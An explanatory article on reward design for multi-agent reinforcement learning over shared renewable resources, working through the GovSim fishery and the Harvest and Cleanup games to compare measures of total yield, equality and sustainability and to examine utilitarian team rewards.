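# Reward design for AI agents that share a resource: total yield, fairness and sustainability

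## Shared resources and agents that learn from reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, act in the same environment, and each learns by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. Reward design means choosing how that number is calculated. This is harder when the agents share a resource that grows back, such as a fish stock, because what one agent takes affects what the others can take later, and because a group can do well in total while some of its members get almost nothing. The designer has to decide both what outcome would be good for the group and what reward to train each agent on, and these decisions may lead to different formulas. Much of the research uses small simulated worlds, including a fishery and two apple-gathering games that recur below.

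### Common-pool resources

*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) defines a common-pool resource by two properties. Keeping users out is costly, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the rest. Fisheries, groundwater basins and irrigation systems all qualify. The second property distinguishes them from public goods such as weather forecasts, which are just as hard to keep people from using but don't run out as more people use them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made this distinction in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), and it matters for one of the apple games.

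A renewable resource has a stock, the amount there now, and a flow, the amount that grows back. The flow depends on the stock. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simulated fishery simple enough for mental arithmetic. Five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately and simultaneously decide how much to catch, then the catches become public and the fishers can talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently. A run lasts twelve months, and a fisher's reward each month is its catch in tons. The simulation, GovSim, also includes a pasture and a polluted river that follow the same mathematics. The original experimenters prompted language models to act as the fishers but did not train them, so the reward served only as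 a score. Others have since trained agents on the same lake.

If the fishers leave 50 tons, 50 tons grow back. If they leave 20, only 20 grow back, and if they leave 80, the lake's 100-ton ceiling limits growth to 20. The most they can catch month after month is 50 tons, or 10 per fisher. They can also hold a smaller stock steady. At 60 tons, a joint catch of 30 leaves 30, which double to 60. GovSim counts this as sustainable because the stock does not shrink, even though the catch is well below the maximum. If the fishers limited their joint catch to 10 for one month, the lake would return to 100 tons and they could then catch 50 every month instead of 30.

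If one fisher takes 11 tons instead of 10, once, the lake starts the next month at 98 tons. If all five share the cut that restores it, each gives up 0.4 tons. The fisher has gained 1 ton and lost 0.4, while the group has gained 1 and lost 2. A sole owner of the lake would bear the whole loss, and so would not take the extra ton. With two fishers, the one who takes it gains as much as he loses, and with three or more he gains more than he loses. Hardin (1968) made the same calculation in *The Tragedy of the Commons* for a herdsman adding an animal to a shared pasture. The herdsman's gain is nearly +1, and his part of the damage is only a fraction of −1. If nobody makes the cut, and one fisher takes 11 tons every month while the other four keep to 10, the lake falls to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38 tons, and in the sixth month it is empty.

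The result holds beyond this particular lake. In *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction*, De Feo, Fabbri and colleagues (2025) solved a model of a resource that moves between regions, like fish between national waters, under three growth laws. They compared a planner who maximises the sum of everyone's utility with competitors who each maximise their own. Two or more competitors together extract more from a given stock than the planner would, and the stock settles at a lower level. In one of the three cases, where utility is the logarithm of the catch, each competitor takes the fraction of the stock that the planner would allow the whole group, so five competitors together take five times as much from a given stock as the planner would.

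### Markov games, returns and equilibrium

Such situations are usually modeled as a Markov game. The definition in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) goes back to a 1994 paper by Littman. The game has a state, which on the lake is the number of tons. Every agent picks an action, and a rule, which may involve chance, determines the next state from the current state and these actions. Another rule gives each agent its own reward. An agent's policy maps whatever the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In the apple games, an agent observes only a small window around itself.

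An agent's return is the total reward it collects. Many studies discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. A discount factor looks like a technical setting, but it can decide the fate of the lake. Ten tons a month for ever are worth 10/(1 − γ), which is 100 tons when γ is 0.9. Emptying the lake at once gives each fisher 20 tons. Below γ = 0.5 the second figure is the larger one, and then even five fishers in perfect agreement would do best to take everything now.

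Agents learn by trying actions and shifting their policies towards those that led to higher returns. They usually learn independently, so each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because the others are learning too (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*). An action that brought high returns early in training may stop doing so later.

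A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, rebuilt the GovSim fishery for learning agents, each of which can request up to 50 tons a month. When requests exceed the stock, the simulation hands out the fish one ton at a time to random agents that still want more, until the lake is empty. Under these rules, everyone asking for 50 tons is an equilibrium. Each of the five fishers gets 20 tons on average, and the fishery collapses after a month. A fisher who asks for only 10 tons halves its own catch without preventing the collapse, because the other four still request 200 tons in total. If all five asked for 10 tons each month, each would catch 120 tons over the year. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model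 of common-pool resource appropriation*, call such equilibria socially deficient and regard them as typical of common-pool resources.

The same lake also has a good equilibrium, in which every fisher asks for 10 tons when the lake is full and 50 when it is not. With γ = 0.9, this policy is worth 100 tons to each fisher. A fisher who takes 50 tons in the first month leaves 20 for the next, gets about 4 of those when everyone asks for 50, and ends with roughly 54, so nobody gains by deviating. We therefore cannot tell from equilibrium analysis alone whether a group of learners will preserve the lake or empty it.

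Game theorists call this kind of threat a grim trigger, and people seem not to use it. *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* reports a large comparison of field cases in which Ostrom's team found no group of harvesters relying on it. They instead found rules about who may use the resource and how much each may take, with monitoring and local sanctions. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules of this sort, and 18 of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers performed well. Ostrom and colleagues describe tragedies of the commons as "real, but not inevitable". The prediction of tragedy did hold where users do not know one another and cannot communicate, and so cannot form agreements. Independent learners that cannot communicate start out in roughly that position.

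### Environment reward, training reward and social welfare

Discussions of reward design often run three quantities together, and a good deal of confusion follows.

The environment reward is what an agent receives under the rules of its world, such as tons of fish or apples, minus any fines. The agent's return is the sum of this reward over an episode. From here on, "welfare" means only this return. It stands in for the interests the agent serves, such as those of a fishing firm that runs it, and implies nothing about whether the agent has feelings.

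The training reward is the signal the agent learns from. By default it equals the environment reward, but a designer can change it without altering the lake. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained one group of learners on each agent's own catch and another on the group's average catch. The fish, the permitted catches and the doubling rule were the same for both. With five fishers, the group trained on individual catch emptied the lake in the first month, and the group trained on average catch did not. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) instead subtracted a penalty from the signal when an agent earned more or less than the others. They call the environment's reward "extrinsic" and the modified signal "subjective".

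Whoever judges the group uses a social welfare function, which combines all the agents' returns into one number. Suppose five fishers catch a total of 600 tons from the lake in a year. Each might catch 120 tons, or three might catch 200 tons each while two catch nothing. A function that adds up the returns gives 600 in both cases, while one that takes the lowest return gives 120 in the first case and 0 in the second.

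A designer can use a welfare function only to evaluate the group, while training each agent on its own catch, or can also use it as the training reward, as when every agent learns from the group's total. Judging the group by its training rewards does not work. If the reward subtracts two tons from a fisher's catch because the fisher is ahead of the others, the fisher has still caught those two tons, and an evaluator who adds up the rewards will wrongly count the penalty as a loss to the fishery.

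An agent's return may also include rewards and penalties that don't come from the resource. In Hughes and colleagues' version of the apple games, agents can fine one another. A fine takes 1 point from the agent that imposes it and 50 from its target, so an agent that eats 60 apples and receives one fine ends with a return of 10. A group can therefore keep its orchard in excellent condition and still have very low returns.

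### Harvest and Cleanup

Both games take place on a two-dimensional grid, where an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Hughes and colleagues used five agents.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples. The chance that an empty spot regrows its apple in a given step depends on how many apples lie within two moves of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait at that chance |
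|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

Within a 1,000-step episode, a patch thinned to a single apple recovers very slowly, and a stripped patch stays bare until the game resets. An agent can harvest sustainably by picking from the dense regions and leaving the apples that connect one patch to the next. The game comes from Perolat and colleagues, whose agents could fire a "time-out beam" that removed its target from play for 25 steps, but could not fine each other. In their tests, an agent alone on a small map learned to conserve its apples, so the difficulty comes from sharing them.

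In Cleanup, apples grow in a field whose water comes from a river some distance away, and waste builds up in the river. Apples appear more slowly as the waste increases, and stop appearing once it covers 40% of the river. Each episode begins with the river in that condition, so an agent has to leave the field and clean it before any agent can eat. The agents that stay in the field are best placed to collect the apples that result.

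Cleanup is a public-goods problem, and Harvest is a commons problem. In Cleanup, a cleaner river makes apples grow faster for everybody, and no agent uses up the cleanliness by benefiting from it, although the apples themselves still go to whoever gets there first. An agent that stands still in Harvest harms nobody and may help the trees recover, whereas five agents that stand still in Cleanup earn nothing.

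### Social dilemmas and Schelling diagrams

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet individuals have a reason not to. The standard examples are two-player games in which each player chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player may defect out of greed, to get 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, or out of fear, to get 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Chicken involves only greed, and Stag Hunt only fear. In Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 each and a player who exploits a cooperator gets only 3, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

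No single move on the lake or in the orchard is "cooperate", since picking one apple may be prudent or ruinous depending on what is growing around it. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the label to whole policies and compare the long-run returns those policies earn. They call a Markov game with this structure a sequential social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to any number of agents. One sorts out some policies as cooperating and others as defecting, and three conditions must hold:

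1. Each agent earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.
2. Each agent earns more when all cooperate than when it cooperates and defectors exploit it.
3. Defecting pays better than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), or when many others do (greed), or in both cases.

They call the dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best policy over a short enough period. Harvest and Cleanup both meet this definition, because the selfish act brings a reward immediately and the damage comes later.

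A payoff table gets unwieldy with more than two players, so researchers use a Schelling diagram instead. The diagram is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied choices between two options where each person's choice affects the others. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* opens with the example of an ice-hockey player who goes without a helmet, partly because he believes wearing one would put him at a disadvantage. The horizontal axis of the diagram shows how many of the other agents cooperate. One curve shows the return to an agent that cooperates, and a second shows the return to an agent that defects. Where the defection curve is higher, a self-interested agent defects.

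The five-fisher lake yields such a diagram directly. Let cooperating mean asking for 10 tons every month and defecting mean asking for 50, under the rules of Bharadwaj and colleagues. The approximate returns over twelve months, in tons and without discounting, are these:

| Other fishers who cooperate | Return from cooperating | Return from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 22.5 |
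| 2 | 10 | 27 |
| 3 | 14 | 35 |
| 4 | 120 | 54 |

The first two conditions hold, since 120 exceeds both 20 and 10. Fear is present because defecting earns more in the top four rows. Greed is absent because a fisher whose four neighbours all cooperate earns 120 by cooperating and only 54 by defecting. With these two policies, the lake is a five-player Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium in which everybody cooperates and another in which everybody defects. The cooperative equilibrium is fragile, because a single defector among the other four makes defection the better reply.

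A shorter horizon changes the kind of dilemma. If the fishers count only the first four months, joint cooperation is worth 40 tons, while a lone defector still gets 54 because all its gains come in the first two months. The fishers now have a reason to defect out of greed as well as fear, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same is true for any horizon from three to five months.

Nobody can calculate the curves for Harvest and Cleanup this way, so Hughes and colleagues obtained them by training agents. In Harvest, they produced cooperators by altering the game so that certain agents could not pick apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they produced defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the remaining agents a small group reward to encourage cleaning. The resulting diagrams met the conditions in both games. Such a diagram still depends on the policies used to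 produce it. As Leibo and colleagues point out, cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, and the researcher has to choose the cut-offs. On the lake, a defector who asks for 15 tons instead of 50 would give different curves.

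## Measuring total yield, equality and the state of the resource

When agents share a resource, every agent can become a better harvester while all of them earn less, so a designer can't follow their progress by watching their returns, as they could with a single agent. Perolat and colleagues concluded that no single number adequately describes such a group, and they proposed four measures: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

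### The four measures

Suppose N agents play an episode of T steps and earn undiscounted returns R₁, R₂, …, R_N. Each measure below is an average over many episodes.

Efficiency is the group's total reward per step:

Efficiency = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T

A group that catches 600 tons of fish in twelve months has an efficiency of 50 tons a month. If all runs are the same length, ranking them by efficiency gives the same order as ranking them by total catch.

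Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a statistic that economists use for inequality of income:

Equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The numerator adds up the gaps between agents' returns, counting each pair twice. Equality is 1 if all returns are the same and 1/N if one agent has everything.

Sustainability is the average time at which the agents collect their rewards:

Sustainability = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

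Here tᵢ is the average of the time steps at which agent i received a reward. It stays near the middle of the episode if the agents harvest steadily, and falls if they strip an orchard early, because most of their rewards then come at the start.

Peace applies to games in which agents can remove one another from play, as they can with the time-out beam in Harvest:

Peace = (N × T − steps that agents spent in time-out) / T

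This is the average number of agents in play, so twelve agents that never tag one another score 12.

### Twelve learners in an orchard

Perolat and colleagues placed twelve agents on an open Harvest map. Each agent learned independently with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each action. The agents received no reward for leaving apples unpicked or for hitting another agent with the beam. Training had three phases.

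The orchard stayed healthy for roughly the first 900 episodes, the phase the researchers call naivety. The agents began by moving at random and eating whatever apples they ran into, and efficiency was already close to its peak. They gradually learned to head for the dense patches. They also learned not to fire the beam, which brought them no benefit, so peace rose, but sustainability was already falling.

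The next phase, tragedy, lasted from about episode 900 to episode 1,500. The agents now collected apples so quickly that the apples had no time to grow back. At the worst point, they had taken every apple on the map by about halfway through each episode, and they collected less than half as many apples as at the start, when they moved at random.

In the last phase, maturity, efficiency and sustainability both recovered and ended slightly above their starting levels. The agents had learned that when apples are scarce, tagging a rival with the beam lets them eat the apples the rival would have taken. They first did this when apples were very scarce, then when apples were increasingly plentiful. Because some agents were always in time-out, fewer were harvesting at any moment, and the stock lasted through the whole episode.

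Peace fell throughout the recovery, which suggests that the recovery came from agents using the beam on each other rather than from learned restraint. Efficiency and sustainability alone could not distinguish between these causes. In a control run with the beam disabled, sustainability finished considerably lower and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended, which supports this explanation.

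The recovered state was also not the best possible one. Late in training, the researchers drew a Schelling diagram that compared agents that tag with agents that don't. Tagging gave an agent a higher return however many of the others tagged, so in equilibrium everyone tags. But the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers.

Other groups may never recover. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten independent Q-learners in a rebuilt version of Harvest that also had a time-out beam. Their average return peaked near 67 early in training and then declined to about 50, while the average time of reward fell steadily from about step 480 to about step 260. The agents seem to have gone through naivety and tragedy without reaching maturity. The map and the number of agents differ from the original, so it is hard to say what caused the different result.

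### Exclusion, sustainability and inequality

A sole owner has no reason to overharvest, so Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent could become one. They gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others out and harvest sustainably there. The other eleven depleted most of the remaining map and earned less.

The researchers then gave every agent the beam and compared four maps with the same number of agents. On two of them, walls enclosed regions with a single entrance, which one agent can guard fairly easily. A third had more entrances, and the fourth had no interior walls. The easier it was to keep others out, the more unequal the returns became. On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn how to hold a region took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up where the regions were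 equally rich, but never did where one region had denser apples. On the two more open maps, the first agent to learn had no such advantage.

Exclusion therefore protected part of the resource and made the group less equal. Two later experiments found a similar tension without territories. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) trained four agents to control valves on a shared water supply. They compared several learning algorithms, some of which let connected agents send each other messages. When all agents cooperated, NeurComm scored higher than the other messaging algorithms on total reward and sustainability, but lower on equality.

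Wu found the same pattern after adding reputation to Harvest. Agents formed opinions of one another, for example thinking worse of an agent they saw eating one of the last two apples in view, and each agent's training reward included its own reputation. When opinions spread to the whole population, the group had the highest total yield and sustainability of all the versions but the lowest equality. When agents shared opinions only with others nearby, the group kept most of the gain in sustainability and stayed as equal as before, so a designer can sometimes avoid this common trade-off.

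### Five outcomes on the lake

The GovSim lake, with its five fishers and twelve months, is simple enough to check these measures by hand. Here are five ways the year could go if the lake starts full, with 100 tons of fish:

- **A, equal restraint.** Each fisher catches 10 tons every month.
- **B, immediate depletion.** The fishers empty the lake in the first month and get 20 tons each.
- **C, unequal restraint.** The group catches 50 tons every month but divides it unevenly, in the same proportions throughout.
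- **D, late depletion.** Each fisher catches 10 tons a month for eleven months. In the twelfth they empty the lake and get 20 tons each.
- **E, one fisher shut out.** Four fishers share the 50 tons equally every month, and the fifth catches nothing.

| Outcome | Catch of each fisher (tons) | Total | Lowest | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120, 120, 120, 120, 120 | 600 | 120 | 1.00 |
| B | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 20 | 1.00 |
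| C | 200, 160, 120, 80, 40 | 600 | 40 | 0.73 |
| D | 130, 130, 130, 130, 130 | 650 | 130 | 1.00 |
| E | 150, 150, 150, 150, 0 | 600 | 0 | 0.80 |

Real agents have produced some of these outcomes. Bharadwaj and colleagues had five learners explore the same actions together and judge each action by what happens if everyone takes it. Each learner ended up catching 120 tons, as in A. Their independent learners averaged 20 tons each, as in B, though their catches were not quite equal. Four of the thirteen language models in the main comparison by Piatti and colleagues (2024) also averaged exactly 20 units per agent, and never got past the first month.

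D has the highest total and the highest minimum in the table. No group can catch more than 650 tons from this lake in a year. Over any period, the catch equals the opening stock plus growth minus the closing stock. The lake opens with 100 tons and grows by at most 50 tons a month, and growth after the twelfth harvest comes too late to catch. The maximum catch is therefore 100 + 11 × 50 = 650 tons, which the fishers can reach only by leaving no fish after the twelfth harvest.

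*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a common-pool game with the same property. In each of twenty rounds, each player extracts either with restraint or intensively. The total is highest when everyone shows restraint for nineteen rounds and then takes the entire stock in the last. The researchers rescale totals so that the worst possible total is 0 and the best is 1. A group that shows restraint in all twenty rounds and leaves a full stock scores about 0.95, less than the group that takes the entire stock in the last round.

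### Equality when one agent gets nothing

Equality is higher in E than in C, although one fisher in E catches nothing and the worst-off fisher in C catches 40 tons. This is because the Gini coefficient depends on the gaps between all pairs of agents. In E, the four successful fishers catch the same amount, so only four of the ten pairs have a gap. Each gap is 150 tons, for a total of 600 tons. In C, every pair has a gap, and the gaps total 800 tons. Counting each pair twice and dividing by 2 × 5 × 600 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.20 for E and 0.27 for C.

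The equality measure becomes less sensitive to the exclusion of one agent as the group grows. If one agent out of N gets nothing and the rest share equally, equality is 1 − 1/N. That is 0.92 with twelve agents and 0.99 with a hundred, which most readers would take for a nearly perfect distribution. The lowest return is 0 in both cases, so researchers should report it alongside equality.

The equality score also doesn't depend on the size of the total catch. A and B both score 1, though every fisher catches six times as much in A. The formula requires returns that are not negative. In games where agents can fine one another, heavy fines can push the group's total towards zero or below, and the fraction then no longer measures equality.

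### Reward timing, survival and over-usage

In outcome A, each fisher catches something in every month from 1 to 12, so the average time of reward is 6.5 months. It is also 6.5 months in D, because the formula depends only on whether a fisher caught anything in a given month, so the double catch in month 12 counts the same as any other. Weighting each month by the size of the catch would make the measure worse, since D would then score 6.9, higher than A. The extreme case is a group that doesn't fish for eleven months and empties the lake in the twelfth. Its average time of reward is 12, the highest possible, and each fisher gets the same 20 tons as in B.

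The average does reveal depletion early or midway through an episode, which was the problem in the orchard. It can also distinguish between runs with similar totals. In the version of Wu's experiment where agents relied only on their own observations, different runs yielded similar numbers of apples at very different times. But the average only measures when rewards arrive. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), which adopts all four measures for a similar game, says sustainability reflects "the temporal distribution of rewards", which describes the measure more accurately than its name does.

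Piatti and colleagues gave GovSim a set of measures closer to the resource:

- **Survival time** is the last month in which the stock is above the collapse level of 5 tons.
- **Survival rate** is the share of runs that reach month 12.
- **Total gain** is what one agent collects over the whole run.
- **Efficiency** is the group's catch as a share of 600 tons, with a maximum of 1.
- **Equality** uses the same formula as before.
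- **Over-usage** is the share of catches that exceed the sustainability threshold, the most that can be taken without the stock being lower next month.

Survival time is calculated from the stock before the harvest. In D the lake still holds 100 tons when month 12 begins, so its survival time is 12, the same as in A, and D counts as a success in the survival rate. GovSim's efficiency is also 1 for both, because of the cap.

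Over-usage reflects the emptied lake only if each agent's catch is compared with a threshold for one agent. When the lake holds 100 tons, the threshold for the whole group is 50 tons. The printed GovSim formula compares each agent's catch with that group threshold. Nobody takes more than 20 tons in D, so the formula, read literally, gives an over-usage of zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare each catch with one agent's share of the threshold, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. The table below uses their version.

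| Outcome | Average time of reward (months) | Survival time (months) | Over-usage | Lake after the last regrowth (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 12 | 0% | 100 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| C | 6.5 | 12 | 40% | 100 |
| D | 6.5 | 12 | 8% | 0 |
| E | 6.5, leaving out the fifth fisher | 12 | 80% | 100 |

Over-usage distinguishes D from A, but it is low in D because only 5 of the 60 monthly catches are too large. It is far higher in C and E, even though the lake is full all year, because some fishers take more than an equal share while others take less, and the joint catch stays at 50 tons. Over-usage measured this way does not separate unfairness from harm to the stock.

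Comparing the group's joint catch with the group's threshold would fix that. C and E would then score zero, while D would exceed the threshold in one month out of twelve. But a joint figure doesn't show who took too much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies groups in which one agent has more power than the rest, so it reports over-usage per head, separately for the dominant agent and its subordinates.

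Over-usage counts excessive catches regardless of their size. A joint catch of 51 tons from a full lake leaves 98 tons for the next month, and a joint catch of 100 tons leaves none, but each counts as one month of over-usage. This can make the measure misleading. In the results of Piatti and colleagues, agents running on Llama-3-8B exhausted the resource in the first month of every run with an over-usage of 20%, while agents running on Qwen-110B lasted 4.5 months on average with an over-usage of 47%.

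### Scores that combine several measures

Some researchers merge the measures into one score, which can hide these problems. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a weight of one quarter each to survival time, survival rate and over-usage, on the grounds that these assess sustainability directly, and one eighth each to total gain and equality. Outcome D scores higher on this formula than C or E, even though its lake is empty and theirs are full. It gets full marks for both survival measures and equality, and loses little or nothing for over-usage.

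Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, define a "Sustainability Index" with no term for the resource at all:

Sustainability Index = (1 − Gini coefficient) × total return

On the lake, this gives 650 for D, 600 for A, 480 for E, 440 for C and 100 for B. D, the group that empties the lake at the end, comes first, and the group that shuts out one fisher scores higher than the group in which everyone catches something.

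The researchers used the index to evaluate a training method that aims for a high total while limiting how much any agent could gain by switching to another action. They compared it with two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, in a version of Harvest with 500-step episodes:

| Method | Total return | Gini coefficient | Sustainability Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134 | 0.26 | 99 |
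| MAPPO | 117 | 0.18 | 95 |
| QMIX | 94 | 0.40 | 59 |

The new method scores higher than MAPPO on the index because it collected more apples, even though they were less equally distributed. The index does not depend on how many apples were left at step 500. Lee and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that their method avoids depleting the resource. It is indirect evidence, since agents that strip an orchard early usually end up with a low total, as B does on the lake.

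### Measuring the stock

Total return, equality, the average time of reward and the Sustainability Index can all be calculated from the rewards alone. But sustainability depends on how much of the resource is left, and rewards measure only what the agents took, so it has to be measured on the stock.

The simplest such measure is the closing stock, in the last column of the table above. It separates A, C and E from B and D regardless of who caught what. Adding it to the catch removes D's apparent advantage, since A then totals 700 tons and D 650. This sum treats a ton in the water as worth the same as a ton caught, which is a value judgement. A group that expects to keep fishing would value the ton in the water more, because a full lake yields 50 tons every month.

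Closing stock can hide a near collapse, so the lowest stock of the year, measured after each harvest, is also needed. Suppose the fishers take 95 tons in the first month and then stop. The remaining 5 tons double each month to 10, 20, 40 and 80, and the lake is full again by the start of month 6. It closes the year at 100 tons, although catching one more ton in the first month would have destroyed the stock permanently. The lowest stock is 5 tons here, compared with 50 in A.

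In Harvest, the corresponding figure is the number of apples still on the map, but their location also matters. A dense patch of twenty apples will regrow much faster than twenty single apples scattered across the map.

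## Maximising the sum of rewards

The simplest way to judge a group is to add up what its members get. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N, the utilitarian social welfare function is

W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N

and the best outcome is the one with the largest W. Dividing W by N gives the average return, which ranks outcomes in the same order as long as the number of agents is fixed.

On the five-fisher lake, this rule ranks D (late depletion) first with 650 tons. A (equal restraint), C (unequal restraint) and E (one fisher shut out) tie at 600, and B (immediate depletion) comes last with 100. The rule therefore scores a year in which everyone catches 120 tons the same as a year in which one fisher catches nothing. If the fishers count only twelve months, they also maximise the sum by emptying the lake in the last one. Many people would reject both results, so the argument for the rule needs careful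 examination.

### Harsanyi's argument

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known defence of adding up people's utilities in 1953 and 1955, and restated it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975). In his argument, someone must choose between two ways of organising a society without knowing which place in it they will occupy. They assume an equal chance, 1/N, of being each of its N members. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, which here is the average of the members' utilities. Harsanyi regards such a choice as a moral judgement, and a choice by someone who already knows their place as only a personal preference.

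In E, the chooser has a four-in-five chance of catching 150 tons and a one-in-five chance of catching nothing. The average is 120 tons, the same as in A, but most people would prefer a certain 120 tons to a one-in-five risk of nothing. Harsanyi's argument allows for this because it averages utilities, and a fisher's first ton may be worth far more to it than its 150th. If utility is the square root of the catch, the averages are 11.4 for D, 11.0 for A, 10.6 for C and 9.8 for E, which breaks the tie in favour of equality. The argument justifies adding up tons only if every ton is worth the same to whoever catches it.

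Harsanyi's second argument does not use the imagined chooser. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with very little mathematics. The argument assumes that individual and moral evaluations of risky prospects both follow expected utility theory. It also assumes Ex-Ante Pareto: a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

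Now compare two coin tosses for two fishers. In one, heads gives both of them a good catch and tails gives both nothing. In the other, heads gives a good catch to the first fisher only, and tails to the second only. Each fisher has a 50% chance of a good catch either way, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. Let M(x, y) be the moral value of the first fisher getting x and the second y, with M(0, 0) set to zero. Then

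½M(x, y) + ½M(0, 0) = ½M(x, 0) + ½M(0, y)

and therefore M(x, y) = M(x, 0) + M(0, y). The value of the whole is the sum of a part for each fisher. A further use of Ex-Ante Pareto shows that each part is proportional to that fisher's own utility, so moral value is a weighted sum of utilities.

Anyone who cares about equality can object that the argument treats the two tosses as equally good, even though the fishers always end up equal after one and never after the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles. They also discuss what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the utility numbers in the theorem may not measure well-being. Both objections matter to a reward designer, who usually starts with numbers such as tons or apples and has no independent measure of what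 they are worth.

### Whether rewards are comparable

The theorem does not determine the weights, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing how well off people are from comparing how much each gains or loses from a change. Utilitarianism needs only comparisons of gains and losses. Adding 1,000 to one fisher's return in every outcome leaves the ranking of outcomes the same, but multiplying that fisher's returns by 1,000 can change it completely.

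Rescaling one agent's reward even slightly can change which outcome maximises the sum. Suppose one fisher's reward is 1.01 per ton, while the others get 1 per ton. The sum in D is then 651.3, but it would be 656.5 if that fisher caught all 650 tons, so maximising the sum now means giving that fisher the entire catch. A programmer can safely rescale the reward of an agent that acts alone, because its best policy stays the same, but rescaling one agent's reward in a group changes how much its interests count relative to the others'.

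Harsanyi argued that we can compare how much different people value things because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so one person can try to estimate what another's circumstances would be worth to them. The reward scales of two programs have no similar common basis. A designer could rescale every agent's returns so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, but Harsanyi agreed with his critic John Rawls that this requires arbitrary moral assumptions. Rescaling would give a hobby angler's best day the same value as a year's food for a village. In the lake and apple games, all rewards are counted in the same unit, fish or apples, so the sum is easy to calculate, but a fish may matter more to some of the people behind the agents than to others.

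### The team reward

A designer who accepts the sum as the objective can train every agent on it directly. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) gives the usual definition, in which each agent's team reward is the average of its teammates' rewards, while each agent still observes and acts independently. Sharing the reward removes the conflict of interest between agents. A fisher that takes an extra ton from the full lake adds 1/N to its training reward this month and loses 2/N next month, so it has a reason to hold back unless it discounts the future heavily.

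Such a signal is hard to learn from. If one of five fishers raises its catch from 5 to 10 tons, the group average rises by 1 ton. With 200 fishers, it rises by 0.025 tons. Suppose each of the other fishers normally takes 10 tons but one time in ten experiments by picking at random from the eight catches that Bharadwaj and colleagues allow, which run from 0 to 50 tons. These experiments shift the average by about 2.5 tons in a typical month with five fishers, and by about 0.44 tons with 200. The effect of the fisher's own choice is less than half the size of this noise in the small group, and about one-seventeenth of it in the large one.

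Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's actions produced a shared reward. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), agents have trouble distinguishing their teammates' exploration from random changes in the environment, and limited observation makes this worse.

When agents share a reward, some learn to do nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how it can start. One agent learns something useful, and the team's reward rises. When a second agent then tries something new, it tends to get in the first one's way and lower the team's reward, so it learns not to act. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that laziness can also arise when an agent fails to learn whether it caused the team's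 reward. They estimated whether each agent's own observations had a causal link to that reward and penalised agents for which they found none. Both the team's results and the agents' individual abilities improved.

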